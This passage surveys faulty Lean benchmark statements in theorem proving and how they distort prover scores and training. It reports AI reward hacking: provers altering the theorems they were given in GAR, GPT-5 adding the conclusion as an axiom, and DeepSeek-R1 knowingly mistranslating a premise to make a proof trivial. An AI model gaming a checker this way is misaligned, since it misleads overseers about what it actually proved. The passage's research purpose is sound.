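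There are two versions. One goes back to Burr, Erdös and colleagues (1996), in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*. It allows only the powers dᵏ and above, for a fixed k ≥ 1, and requires the bases to have no common factor. Two problem collections by Erdős, published in 1997, the year after Erdős died, repeat the question without these restrictions, so that the power d⁰ = 1 is available in every base. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a collection of conjectures in Lean, now contains both. Apart from type annotations, the 1997 version is:

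```lean
∀ D : Finset ℕ, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) → 1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, (d - 1)⁻¹ →
  ∀ᶠ n in Filter.atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0
```

The symbol `∀ᶠ … atTop` means "for all sufficiently large n", and the final 0 is the smallest exponent allowed. The 1996 version replaces this 0 with a non-zero k and adds the condition on common factors.

At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev of Harmonic ran the company's prover Aristotle on the problem, and within hours it produced a Lean proof of the 1997 version. Alexeev described the formal statement as faithful to the website's text and somewhat stronger, according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. The same article quotes Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out an important condition, without which the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known result.

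Brown's criterion concerns a list of positive integers in increasing order, with repeats allowed, that starts with 1. If each term is at most 1 more than the sum of all the terms before it, then every positive integer is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once. Here the list consists of all powers of all the bases:

1. Let M be the next term. For each base d, let dᵉ be its first power not yet listed, so dᵉ ≥ M.
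2. The powers of d already listed are 1, d, …, dᵉ⁻¹. Their sum is (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding this up over all bases gives at least M − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.
4. M is therefore at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier terms, as the criterion requires.

The argument covers every positive integer, not just the large ones. It fails for the 1996 version, where the list lacks 1 and the other small powers. In that version, if the fractions add up to exactly 1, the sum in step 3 can fall short by a fixed amount however large M is.

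Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev responded that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute". Mathematicians on the Lean chat forum were more careful. In the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, which Nguyễn (2025) opened, Kevin Buzzard first wanted someone to confirm that the formal statement was right and that nobody had already solved the problem. If both were true, he wrote, this was a very rare event.

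Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had actually asked, but that it settled the easier version and seemed to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom put the easier version at the level of a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it in 30 years. Erdős might have miswritten the question in the two later collections. But the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. Google DeepMind credits Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the easier version and lists the harder one only as a conjecture.

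The Lean code translated the 1997 text faithfully, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem. Recognizing the gap required knowing the 1996 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Bloom does this kind of work for the whole website and works out the most sensible version of a problem where Erdős was ambiguous. AI has since settled much harder Erdős problems, including the unit distance problem in May 2026.

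Such gaps are common when a system attempts many problems at once. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a system that writes proofs in ordinary language, giving it the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Of 200 candidate solutions that experts could grade, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed what Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on misreadings that often made the problem trivial. Most of these misreadings arose because the system lacked the website's definitions of ambiguous terms, so the 50 out of 63 is weak evidence of how many problem texts are faulty.

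### Any two theorems imply each other

Under the definition at the start of this section, no true statement is weaker than the intended claim once someone proves that claim, which is a serious flaw. If A and B are both theorems, one can prove "A implies B" by proving B and ignoring A, and prove "B implies A" the same way. All theorems are therefore logically equivalent, including the even-function theorem with the conclusion a = 0 and its weakened version with a ≤ 1.

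In Problem 124, "easier" describes the 1997 version better than "weaker". The 1997 version is proved, so showing that it does not imply the 1996 version would require showing that the 1996 version is false. The 1996 version implies the 1997 version for bases with no common factor, because a sum that uses only higher powers is still allowed when lower ones are available. But the 1997 version also covers bases such as 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, which satisfy the condition on the fractions but fall outside the 1996 version because they are all even.

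The numerical-analysis audit has the same difficulty. If its two questions about implication are taken literally, the answer to both is yes for any true Lean theorem and any true theorem in the textbook. Meek and colleagues also require the two statements to be semantically similar, which brings back the judgement that the questions were meant to make precise.

A more formal repair counts B as a consequence of A only if a particular set of tactics can derive B within a fixed time, with A as an extra hypothesis. `linarith` immediately derives a ≤ 1 from the theorem with a = 0. In the other direction, the extra hypothesis helps little, and the tactics have to prove a = 0 almost from scratch.

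For easy theorems, the tactics may prove the conclusion without using the hypothesis. `norm_num` proves 2⁶ + 6² = 100 whether or not it has 1 + 1 = 2 as a hypothesis, so the two statements would pass the test as equivalent. Discarding cases in which the tactics succeed without the hypothesis would make the test inconclusive on easy problems, which are common in school mathematics. Importing a larger library has the same effect as allowing more time, because the tactics can prove any theorem already in the library in one step.

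Tighter limits cause the opposite error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues compare two translations of a ProofNet exercise about perfect sets. One states that the set is closed and equal to its set of cluster points, and the other uses Mathlib's predicate `Perfect`. Mathematicians switch freely between these descriptions, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent. A test that can't find this proof in time would reject a faithful translation. No single limit suits both this exercise and the easy one.

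The test also needs a trusted formal version to compare with, which a dataset produced in bulk doesn't have. *Discover and Prove* lists BEq, a published equivalence test of this kind, among the methods that cannot guarantee that a formal statement matches the informal problem. The paper's annotators rechecked every statement by hand.

People recognize most weakened statements by comparing conditions rather than whole theorems. The number 1/2 satisfies a ≤ 1 but not a = 0. In the Sylow exercise, p = 1 satisfies the translator's condition but not the textbook's, and none of the seven theorems that replaced Theorem 550A covers an 8 × 8 matrix. One such example proves that two conditions differ, regardless of any limit on tactics or time, but failing to find one does not prove that they are equivalent.

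## How worthless statements distort reported success rates

A prover gets as much credit for proving the weakened Sylow exercise as for proving a faithful version, and failing to prove a false statement counts like any other failure. Degenerate statements therefore raise reported pass rates, and unprovable ones lower them. If a benchmark contains both, the errors partly cancel.

### The measured rate and the true rate

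Suppose that a share d of a benchmark's items are degenerate and a prover solves all of them. A share u are unprovable, so it solves none of those. On the remaining items it solves a share s, which is the rate a reader wants to know. The measured rate is then

d + (1 − d − u)s.

For d = u = 0.1 and s = 0.5, this is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The score equals s even though a fifth of the benchmark is defective. An equally able prover that misses the degenerate items, perhaps because it never checks the hypotheses for a contradiction, scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Two provers differed in this way on the miniF2F problem mathd_algebra_275.

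The measured rate minus the true rate is d(1 − s) − us, so the error depends on the prover as well as the benchmark. With the same d and u, a weak prover with s = 0.1 scores 18% and a strong one with s = 0.9 scores 82%. The benchmark overstates the weak prover's success rate and understates the strong one's, which narrows the gap between them from 80 points to 64. No prover can score above 1 − u.

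The formula simplifies by counting every degenerate item as solved, although some weakened statements are still hard and provers fail on them. It also excludes defective items from s, whereas people who correct a benchmark usually repair them, and the repaired items may be easier or harder than the rest.

### Proved statements as a training set

Expert iteration trains only on statements with an accepted proof, which raises the share of vacuous statements when they are easier to prove. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 translations are vacuous, and a prover proves 95% of those but only 30% of the 950 sound ones. On average, it proves 47.5 vacuous statements and 285 sound ones. Vacuous statements then make up 47.5/332.5, or about 14%, of the proved set, compared with 5% of the original pool.

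The increase depends on the ratio between the two proof rates. If the prover proves only 10% of the sound statements, a third of the proved set is vacuous. If it proves 80%, the vacuous share is about 6%. The share is therefore largest when the prover is weak or the problems are hard, so the first rounds of training are the most affected. False statements increase it further, because they replace sound statements in the pool but can't be proved. With 5% vacuous, 20% false and 75% sound statements and the original proof rates, the vacuous share of the proved set rises to 17%.

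If a prover proves a fraction q of the pool, the share of vacuous statements among the proved ones can be at most 1/q times their share of the whole pool. Goedel-Prover reports proofs for 928,200 of the 1.64 million statements in Goedel-Pset-v1, or 57%, so selection increased the vacuous share by a factor of at most 1.8. Turning this factor into a percentage would require knowing how many statements in the pool were vacuous.

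### What the 2026 audit counted

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. They classed 398 of these (399 in one sentence of the paper) as certified, which is supposed to mean that a machine can check a certificate showing the statement to be unprovable or vacuous. The table below combines the seven versions of miniF2F.

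| Collection | Problems | Findings | Certified | Of these, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 55 |
| FormalMATH-Lite, a subset | 425 | 213 | 6 | 1 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 5 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected ProofNet | 371 | 67 | 1 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 3,166 | 773 | 36 | 11 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 1 |
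| Total | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 | 79 |

The most common findings concern division with no check for a zero divisor (1,518), natural-number subtraction (796), functions such as the square root applied outside their domain (540) and whole-number division (538).

The number of findings divided by the number of problems is not an error rate, as the paper warns. The same problems appear several times, and two of the miniF2F versions contain identical statements in different splits, with 74 findings each. One statement can trigger several checkers, which is why ProverBench has more findings than problems. Most findings are also only warnings. The miniF2F version with the most findings is a revision whose makers checked every statement by hand. It has 193 findings and 8 certified issues, while an early Lean 4 port has 79 findings and 13 certified issues.

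The certified count should also be interpreted carefully. Half of it consists of 199 axioms in ProverBench. Some of these, such as the axiom about all additive maps, make every theorem vacuous. But the paper's example of an unsound axiom, that −1 < −a/(1 + a) for every real a > −1, is true because the right-hand side equals −1 + 1/(1 + a). A true axiom may supply part of a proof, but it can't make a false statement provable.

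Another 79 certified issues are counterexamples, which identify unprovable statements rather than degenerate ones. The other 120 include vacuous theorems, but the published breakdown does not count these separately, so the audit does not provide a value for d.

The checkers also miss most translation errors, because they never compare the Lean code with the informal problem. The audit certifies five issues in ProofNet, but Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (31.8%). In each of three passes, they read every statement, ran a prover and checked whether its proofs exploited flaws in the statements, and searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. Their corrected version is called ProofNet#.

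Experts don't agree on such counts. *ReForm* (2025), which presents a translation model, reports semantic errors in 38.5% of ProofNet's formal statements and 16.4% of miniF2F's. *Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing whole documents, used 300 of the labels behind these figures to compare its own automatic judge with another. The two judges disagreed on 67 items. By the original labels, *Fyan*'s judge was right on 22 of these and the other judge on 45. After the labels were re-verified, the counts were 43 and 24, so at least 21 labels must have changed. The changes reversed the result in favour of *Fyan*'s own judge, so an independent check would be useful. Even so, the error percentages are clearly less certain than reporting them to one decimal place suggests.

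### Twenty repaired items and an unsupported claim about ProofNet

To test the effect on scores directly, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects from four datasets and corrected them by hand. Two provers attempted both versions. Neither solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2.

All 20 original statements were unprovable, so the experiment could only reveal deflated success rates. It also suggests that such items lower scores by less than their share of the benchmark. Correcting them would have raised the scores much more if the provers had solved the repaired items as often as ordinary benchmark problems, although 20 items are too few for a reliable rate.

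On inflation, the paper states that repairing the weakened statements in ProofNet, as ProofNet# does, lowers the pass rates of the provers tested. This is plausible, because s is small on a hard benchmark and d(1 − s) then easily exceeds u·s. But ProofNet# also repairs false statements (the audit's counterexamples fall from five to one), which raises scores. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, so the size of the net effect is unknown.

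### The revision of miniF2F

The best published evidence for both effects comes from Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. They compared the 488 problems with their sources, corrected more than 300 Lean statements and rescored five provers. They also repaired informal statements that lacked information, gave a wrong answer or gave no answer at all. Their main groups of faulty formal statements are:

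- 16 unprovable statements, 13 of them in the test half.
- 88 simplified statements, for example with a part left out or a helpful assumption added.
- 81 excessively simplified statements, whose goal differs substantially from the original.

Together these make up 38% of the benchmark.

One of the unprovable statements assumes ∛r + 1/∛r = 3 for a real number r and concludes r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The translator wrote the cube root as r to the real power 1/3. For negative r, Mathlib defines this power as the real part of a complex number, which is half the cube root of |r|. If r = −(3 + √5)³, the power is (3 + √5)/2 and its reciprocal is (3 − √5)/2, so they sum to 3 and the hypothesis holds. But the conclusion is false because r³ + 1/r³ is negative.

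Ospanov and colleagues released two revised versions. In v2s, the formal and informal statements match and usually include the answer. In v2c, the competition version, the original wording returns, and the prover often has to find the answer or choose among the options. With 32 attempts per problem, these were the scores on the test half:

| Prover | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
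| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Every prover scored lower after the revision, even though it made 13 impossible problems solvable. The paper gives results for each group of repaired statements, so the next table can split the change from the original to v2s by group. The figures are numbers of problems, and the last column is the remainder.

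| Prover | Total change | Unprovable (13) | Simplified (40) | Excessively simplified (45) | Other problems (146) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | −22 | +4 | −6 | −11 | −9 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | −24 | +4 | −6 | −20 | −2 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | −15 | +5 | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | −13 | +5 | −7 | −10 | −1 |
| Goedel-V2 | −19 | +8 | −4 | −6 | −17 |

These results show both inflation and deflation of success rates, and inflation is larger for all five provers. Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B each solved 33 of the 45 excessively simplified problems in their original form. After the repairs they solved 13 and 24 respectively, a large difference that did not show up with the original statements. The repairs did not change the ranking of the five provers on the whole test half.

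The last column gives reason not to attribute the whole drop to simplification. Goedel-V2 lost 17 problems outside the three groups, more than it lost inside them. On the validation half, by contrast, the three groups account for its entire drop of 14. The losses outside the groups could come from chance differences between runs or from changes in how the other statements are written, but the published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

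Not every repair restores lost mathematics. The old version of amc12_2000_p12 was clearly weakened. The problem asks for the maximum of amc + am + mc + ac when a, m and c are non-negative integers that add up to 12, but the old version says only that the value is at most 112, which would still be true with 113 in place of 112. By contrast, aime_1990_p4 counts as simplified because its translator added hypotheses that three denominators are not zero. Removing them only forces a prover to rule out extra cases like those in amc12b_2021_p3.

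Similarly, the old version of mathd_algebra_487 describes two points in the plane by four real coordinates, while the revision uses sets in Mathlib's Euclidean space. Part of the drop in scores therefore reflects how well provers handle Lean's conventions and library.

The revision has errors of its own. The competition version of amc12b_2021_p9 asks for a proof that a number is 2, 4, 6, 30 or 32, but only 2 was an option in the contest. The theorem is still true because the answer is 2. More seriously, Ospanov and colleagues say they provide a formal proof of every revised theorem, but the audit lists three counterexamples in each version. A statement with a valid proof cannot have a counterexample, so either the audited files differ from the proved ones or one of these claims is wrong.

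Unprovable items also limit scores on the original benchmark, where 13 of the 244 test problems are unprovable and no prover can exceed 94.7%. A higher score, such as AlphaProof's 99.6%, requires a corrected copy. Researchers often don't specify which version they used, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain, and a difference of a few points between two papers may come only from using different versions.

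Inflation can be much greater when a system has to translate the problems itself. In another experiment, Ospanov and colleagues gave the informal test problems to Kimina's translation model and passed its output to Goedel-V2. The combination solved 77.5% of the original benchmark when every accepted proof counted, but 49.2% when only proofs that matched the competition problem counted. With the informal and formal statements of v2s, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. Much of the gap on the original benchmark therefore came from faulty problem texts, since even a faithful translation of a faulty text can differ from the competition problem.

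### How much is known about training sets

Audits cover benchmarks far better than training sets. People have read every statement in miniF2F and ProofNet, but these total only 859 problems. None of the audits described here samples Goedel-Pset-v1, Lean Workbook or NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection of formalized competition problems also used for training. *Ax-Prover* reports that translation models produced 19.7% of the NuminaMath-LEAN problems, but it describes only one faulty item, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

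FormalMATH offers a rough comparison because it was also built with autoformalization. Of its 141 certified findings, 55 are counterexamples. The other 86 concern at most 1.5% of its statements, so the checkers proved no more than that share vacuous. This figure leaves out any contradictions too deep for the checkers to find and all weakened statements.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different kind of estimate. If a problem has only one answer, a faithful formal statement should be provable for only one value. In the paper's example, some children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The formal translation requires only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepts proofs for both 3 and 6, which exposes the error. Statements with contradictory hypotheses can also fail this test,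 because every answer becomes provable.

On 626 single-answer problems from a standard set of mathematics questions and two American contests, the test flagged 1.8% of the statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged at least 6.1% of those from open translation models, which are the practical choice for producing statements in bulk. These figures are minimums because the test misses statements that are provable only for one wrong answer, as well as those for which the prover fails to find both proofs.

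Each flagged statement already has a proof, so the selection effect applies fully to these items. If 6.1% of a pool were such statements and a prover proved all of them and 30% of the rest, they would make up 18% of the proved set. If it proved 70% of the rest, they would make up 8%. The true proportion in any existing training set could be higher or lower, because the problems and filters differ.

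Some translations already include a proof. *Lean-GAP* counts 37 declarations by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, out of 2,009, that have the conclusion `True` and a one-word proof written by the model. They contain no `sorry`, so a script that checks only for missing proofs would record them as solved problems.

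## How training teaches provers and problem generators to use worthless statements

A prover trained on proofs of degenerate statements may learn to look for the defects that made them provable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved the miniF2F problem with the faulty fourth root by deriving False from the problem's hypothesis. In the 2025 discussion that Rute started, Thomas Zhu suggested that the model might have learned to recognize and exploit such errors during reinforcement learning.

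### From reward to habit

The argument behind this suggestion has four premises:

- Training rewards a proof when the checker accepts it.
- Translation errors produce contradictions of a few recognizable kinds.
- Looking for a contradiction costs little.
- Training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely.

If all four are true, a prover trained on a pool containing vacuous statements should become more likely to look for contradictory hypotheses, even in new problems.

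In the systems described so far, all or most of the reward depends on whether the proof checker accepts the proof. Some developers add a bonus for short proofs, but if anything this favours proofs from contradictory hypotheses, because most of them are short.

The kinds of error matter because a learned trick is useful only if later statements have similar faults, and many do. Natural-number division turns the exponents 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 all into 0, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the common defects regular enough to write a separate checker for each. Their checker for vacuous theorems tries only the tactics `omega` and `simp`, so the search can take little compute. A prover may not even need a separate attempt for it, because a Lean proof that begins `first | (exfalso; omega) | …` looks for a contradiction and falls back on the ordinary argument if it finds none.

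How strongly training reinforces a proof depends on the method. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice, scores each proof by how far its reward lies above or below the average for sampled proofs of the same statement, divided by the standard deviation. If rewards are 1 or 0 and a share p of the proofs is accepted, the score of an accepted proof is

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p).

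When 0/1 rewards are normalized by the mean and standard deviation of a group of attempts, a successful attempt's advantage is 1 if half the attempts succeed, but about 3.9 if one in 16 does. If the conclusion of a vacuous statement can't be proved without the contradiction in its hypotheses, every accepted proof uses that contradiction. So when few attempts find it, training strongly reinforces the ones that do.

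The premises are plausible, but the evidence for the conclusion is mostly single cases like Zhu's. That case has an innocent explanation, since simplifying the numbers in each hypothesis is a routine first step that happens to produce False on this problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did explicitly switch to `exfalso`, but without the same test on the model before reinforcement learning, nobody can tell at which stage of training it learned to do so.

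Many legitimate proofs derive a contradiction, and Xin and colleagues find and discard vacuous statements by having their own prover look for contradictions in the hypotheses. An increase in `exfalso` steps after training is therefore weak evidence that a prover is exploiting vacuous statements.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could separate a learned habit from an ordinary skill by planting vacuous statements and measuring the prover before and after training. One design would be:

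1. Start with statements that people have checked, and set some aside for testing.
2. Make vacuous copies by adding a hypothesis with a typical translation error. The original hypotheses stay, so the original proof still works and the prover can take either route.
3. Train identical copies of a prover on pools with 0%, 5% and 20% vacuous statements, with the same number of attempts for each.
4. Run every copy on the test statements before and after training, and count the accepted proofs that rely on a contradiction.

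Mei and Douglas already have a method that could count proofs that rely on contradictory hypotheses. They replace a theorem's goal with an opaque proposition called VacQ and compile the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof doesn't depend on the goal, and the most likely reason is a contradiction among the hypotheses. The count would be a minimum, because a proof that splits the goal into two parts and derives a contradiction in each would no longer compile.

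If Zhu is right, contradiction proofs should increase most in the copy that saw the most vacuous statements, and should also appear for kinds of contradiction absent from its pool. An equal increase in the copy that saw only sound statements would suggest general improvement instead. Results on the sound test statements would show how many attempts each copy wastes looking for contradictions that don't exist.

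The experiment would not need much computing time. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which trains a prover together with a problem generator, needed only about 140 hours of H100 computing per training run. Even so, no published prover report seems to include such a measurement.

### Provers that report a defect

Recent reports discuss cheating in the proof more than faults in the statement. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model from the company Meituan. Its training software compares the structure of each submitted theorem with that of the original and rejects proofs that alter the theorem or add axioms. This precaution is sensible because training reinforces any proof the checker accepts, including one that exploits a fault in the checker. But the software still accepts valid proofs of statements that were vacuous to begin with.

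Some systems report false statements instead of exploiting them. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a plasma physics project that sent 220 statements to Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which proved 111 and disproved 28. The disproofs exposed missing hypotheses and an estimate that fails for the electric force, and the researchers repaired the statements and resubmitted them. The median disproof took 29 minutes, while the median unsuccessful search took 5.6 hours. Disproving false statements doesn't catch vacuous ones, which would most likely have been counted among the 111 proved.

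*Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small language model that solves logic puzzles with the help of Z3, an automatic solver. To find out whether a claim follows from some premises, the model has Z3 test whether the premises are compatible with the claim, and then whether they are compatible with its negation. If they are compatible with neither, the premises contradict each other, because the claim would be either true or false in any situation that satisfied them. The model then confirms the contradiction by having Z3 test the premises alone.

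On a puzzle with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, the trained model concluded in three steps that the premises were contradictory, while the base model was still calling the solver on turn 23. The evidence consists of only two transcripts, so it shows that a trained model can diagnose contradictory premises but not how reliably it does so.

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) proposes a scheme in which a model would earn a reward for stopping and proving that the premises contradict each other, and −1 for continuing and claiming that the query is true. The paper argues that Lean can supply this signal because an arbitrary query cannot be proved from contradictory premises without first deriving False, but some queries can be. If the premises are that all men are mortal, that Socrates is a man and that Socrates is not mortal, "Socrates is mortal" follows from the first two alone,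 and Lean would accept the proof. The penalty therefore has to come from a separate check of the premises.

### GAR and the provers that rewrote their problems

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of training that amplifies an unwanted shortcut. Provers that write long chains of reasoning sometimes replace the given theorem with a simpler one and prove that. This shortcut changes the statement rather than exploiting a defect in it.

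GAR trains two models. One, the fuser, combines two informal problems into a harder one. A separate model translates the result into Lean, and the prover then makes 16 attempts at it. If p is the share of attempts that succeed and m is the share that alter the statement, the fuser's reward is

(1 − p)(1 − m) if p > 0, and 0 if p = 0.

The fuser therefore gets the highest reward for problems that the prover rarely solves and does not alter. The prover's reward is 1 − 0.5m, where m is now 1 if the proof alters the statement and 0 otherwise, so altering the statement halves the reward. The published formula has no term for whether the proof is correct, so presumably it applies only to accepted proofs. Wang and colleagues chose a mild penalty because they feared that a complete ban would also suppress useful self-correction.

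To test the penalty, they removed it for both models and retrained Goedel-Prover-V2-8B. The table shows the share of theorems for which at least one of the 16 attempts altered the statement.

| Training step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 42.9% | 48.2% | 60.4% | 71.8% | 74.1% |

With the penalty, the rate stayed below 40% throughout.

The increase is large, but these figures are shares of theorems, not of proofs. If every attempt were equally likely to alter the statement, 43% and 74% of theorems would correspond to about 3% and 8% of attempts. The share of attempts would be higher if alterations were concentrated in certain theorems.

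Some of the increase may also come from harder problems. In the full version of GAR, the original prover's success rate on the fuser's problems fell from 29% to 8% over five steps, and a prover may be more likely to simplify a problem it can't solve. The experiment removed the penalty from both the fuser and the prover, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The penalty also did not eliminate the behaviour. On miniF2F, whose problems do not change during training, full GAR training raised the alteration rate from 24% to 27% for Goedel-Prover-V2 and from 7% to 13% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

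GAR supports the premise that training quickly reinforces a shortcut that earns rewards, but it does not show that provers learn to search for contradictions. Altered statements are also easier to detect, because a program can compare them with the originals. When a prover proves a vacuous statement as given, that comparison finds no change.

### GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) found much less of this behaviour in general-purpose models. It tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to translate the premises into Lean axioms, try to prove the conclusion or its negation, and answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". Lean does not compare the axioms with the English text, so a model could prove anything by inventing an axiom or making the axioms contradictory.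 The paper calls an unfaithful translation "gaming" if it enables a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed, whether or not the model intended this.

In the main version, which the study calls unified generation, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together under three conditions. In the first, it chose the answer freely. In the second, it had to prove a prescribed answer or report failure. The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example of a model reporting failure. The study ran each problem with a prescribed answer twice, once with "true" and once with "false", so a faithful translation of consistent premises could succeed in at most one of the two runs.

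Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in unified generation. When the models could choose freely, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. They reported failure in 40–76% of cases when the answer was prescribed. A judge model rated the translation as faithful in 95 of 124 wrong answers. However, the hint seems to have had an effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong answers given with it came from unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 under the other two conditions.

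Seven of the original problems had contradictory premises, and the models proved both the conclusion and its negation. Each proof may have used a different, consistent part of the premises, so the results don't show that the models searched for contradictions.

Results differed in a two-stage version, in which the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with instructions to supply a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom, and in 12 it introduced a contradiction. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts. On problems where it added axioms in some runs but not in others, the runs with added axioms averaged 2.06 rounds, against 1.31 for the rest.

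DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage, but it mistranslated premises in the first. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule that connects Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that translating the premise as if it were about the last summer Olympics would make the theorem trivial, and then translated it that way. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain" because it identified the axiom as illegitimate.

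The study is evidence against the idea that reasoning models cheat whenever the checker can't detect it. It is weaker evidence about what training does to a prover, because it tested finished models that had an accepted way to report failure. In ordinary prover training, giving up gets no more reward than a wrong proof. The judge also missed some errors, including one where DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into something that Max adores.

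### What low-rated statements teach

Poor statements may also do harm simply because a prover learns less from them than from good ones. In the main experiment on this, Xin and colleagues compared training on proofs of high-rated statements with training on proofs of low-rated ones. The model trained on the high-rated set proved 42.6% of the problems in miniF2F's test half, against 38.1% for the other model. On the validation half, the figures were 48.8% and 41.4%. These gaps amount to 11 and 18 problems out of the 244 in each half.

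These effects are substantial by the paper's own standards. Increasing the number of training proofs from 100,000 to 8 million raised the score on the test half only from 37.7% to 40.2%. However, Xin and colleagues check for contradictory hypotheses in a separate step, so the comparison can't show how vacuous statements affect a prover.

Searching in parallel for proofs of each statement and its negation could worsen the effect of any remaining vacuous statements. The prover trains on whichever proof it finds first, so the training data may pair contradictory hypotheses with the opposite of the intended conclusion.

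### STP and its filters

A problem generator can learn from the same signal. If it is rewarded for writing problems that are hard but solvable, that reward does not favor good mathematics over any other source of difficulty.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, short for Self-play Theorem Prover, train one model to both write and prove statements. As the conjecturer, it receives a theorem with its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and it writes a related conjecture. As the prover, it makes several attempts at the conjecture. The conjecturer then trains on those of its conjectures that pass these filters:

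- The prover solves the conjecture at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.
- The proof uses the given lemma.
- The conjecture is not in the lowest fifth when Dong and Ma divide the length of its shortest proof by the length of the conjecture. They call this the elegancy filter.

They also reweight the remaining conjectures so that their topics resemble those of the problems the prover hasn't solved yet. Otherwise the conjecturer might concentrate on one subject.

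Two of these filters should help catch vacuous statements, although Dong and Ma did not design them for that purpose. A proof from contradictory hypotheses often does not use the lemma, and the elegancy filter removes long statements with very short proofs, such as a one-line proof of False. The protection is incomplete because some conjectures come with only a trivial lemma.

It also covers only the conjecturer's training. The prover trains on correct proofs of any statement that it solves less than half the time. Dong and Ma give more weight to shorter proofs and those that Lean checks faster. If a statement has both a long intended proof and a quick contradiction, the contradiction will probably get more weight.

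STP proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. At least 47% of its conjectures had a proof, whereas at one point in the expert-iteration comparison only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unsolved problems succeeded. More successful proofs provide more training data, but their number doesn't measure how much mathematics the conjectures contain.

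Onda and colleagues note that STP's conjectures still tend to concentrate on particular topics. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes a related problem in Minimo, an earlier system whose conjectures became longer and more complicated instead of deeper. Chen and Li prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems a self-play prover can prove grows exponentially. That count includes degenerate theorems, and they point out that it can also include many closely related ones, such as increasingly complex arithmetic. They therefore propose a measure of diversity that a generator could also maximize.

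### The Guide in Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for much longer than earlier work and observed how a generator deteriorates. Their target problems came from Goedel-Pset-v1. They first removed statements that existing provers solved easily or disproved, then drew 5,000 at random and had GPT-5 mini look for unprovable ones. It rejected 1,677, about a third. This is one model's judgement of an unusually hard sample, so it is not an error rate for the whole dataset. They also told the model to count a statement with contradictory premises as solvable, so this last step left vacuous statements among the 3,323 targets.

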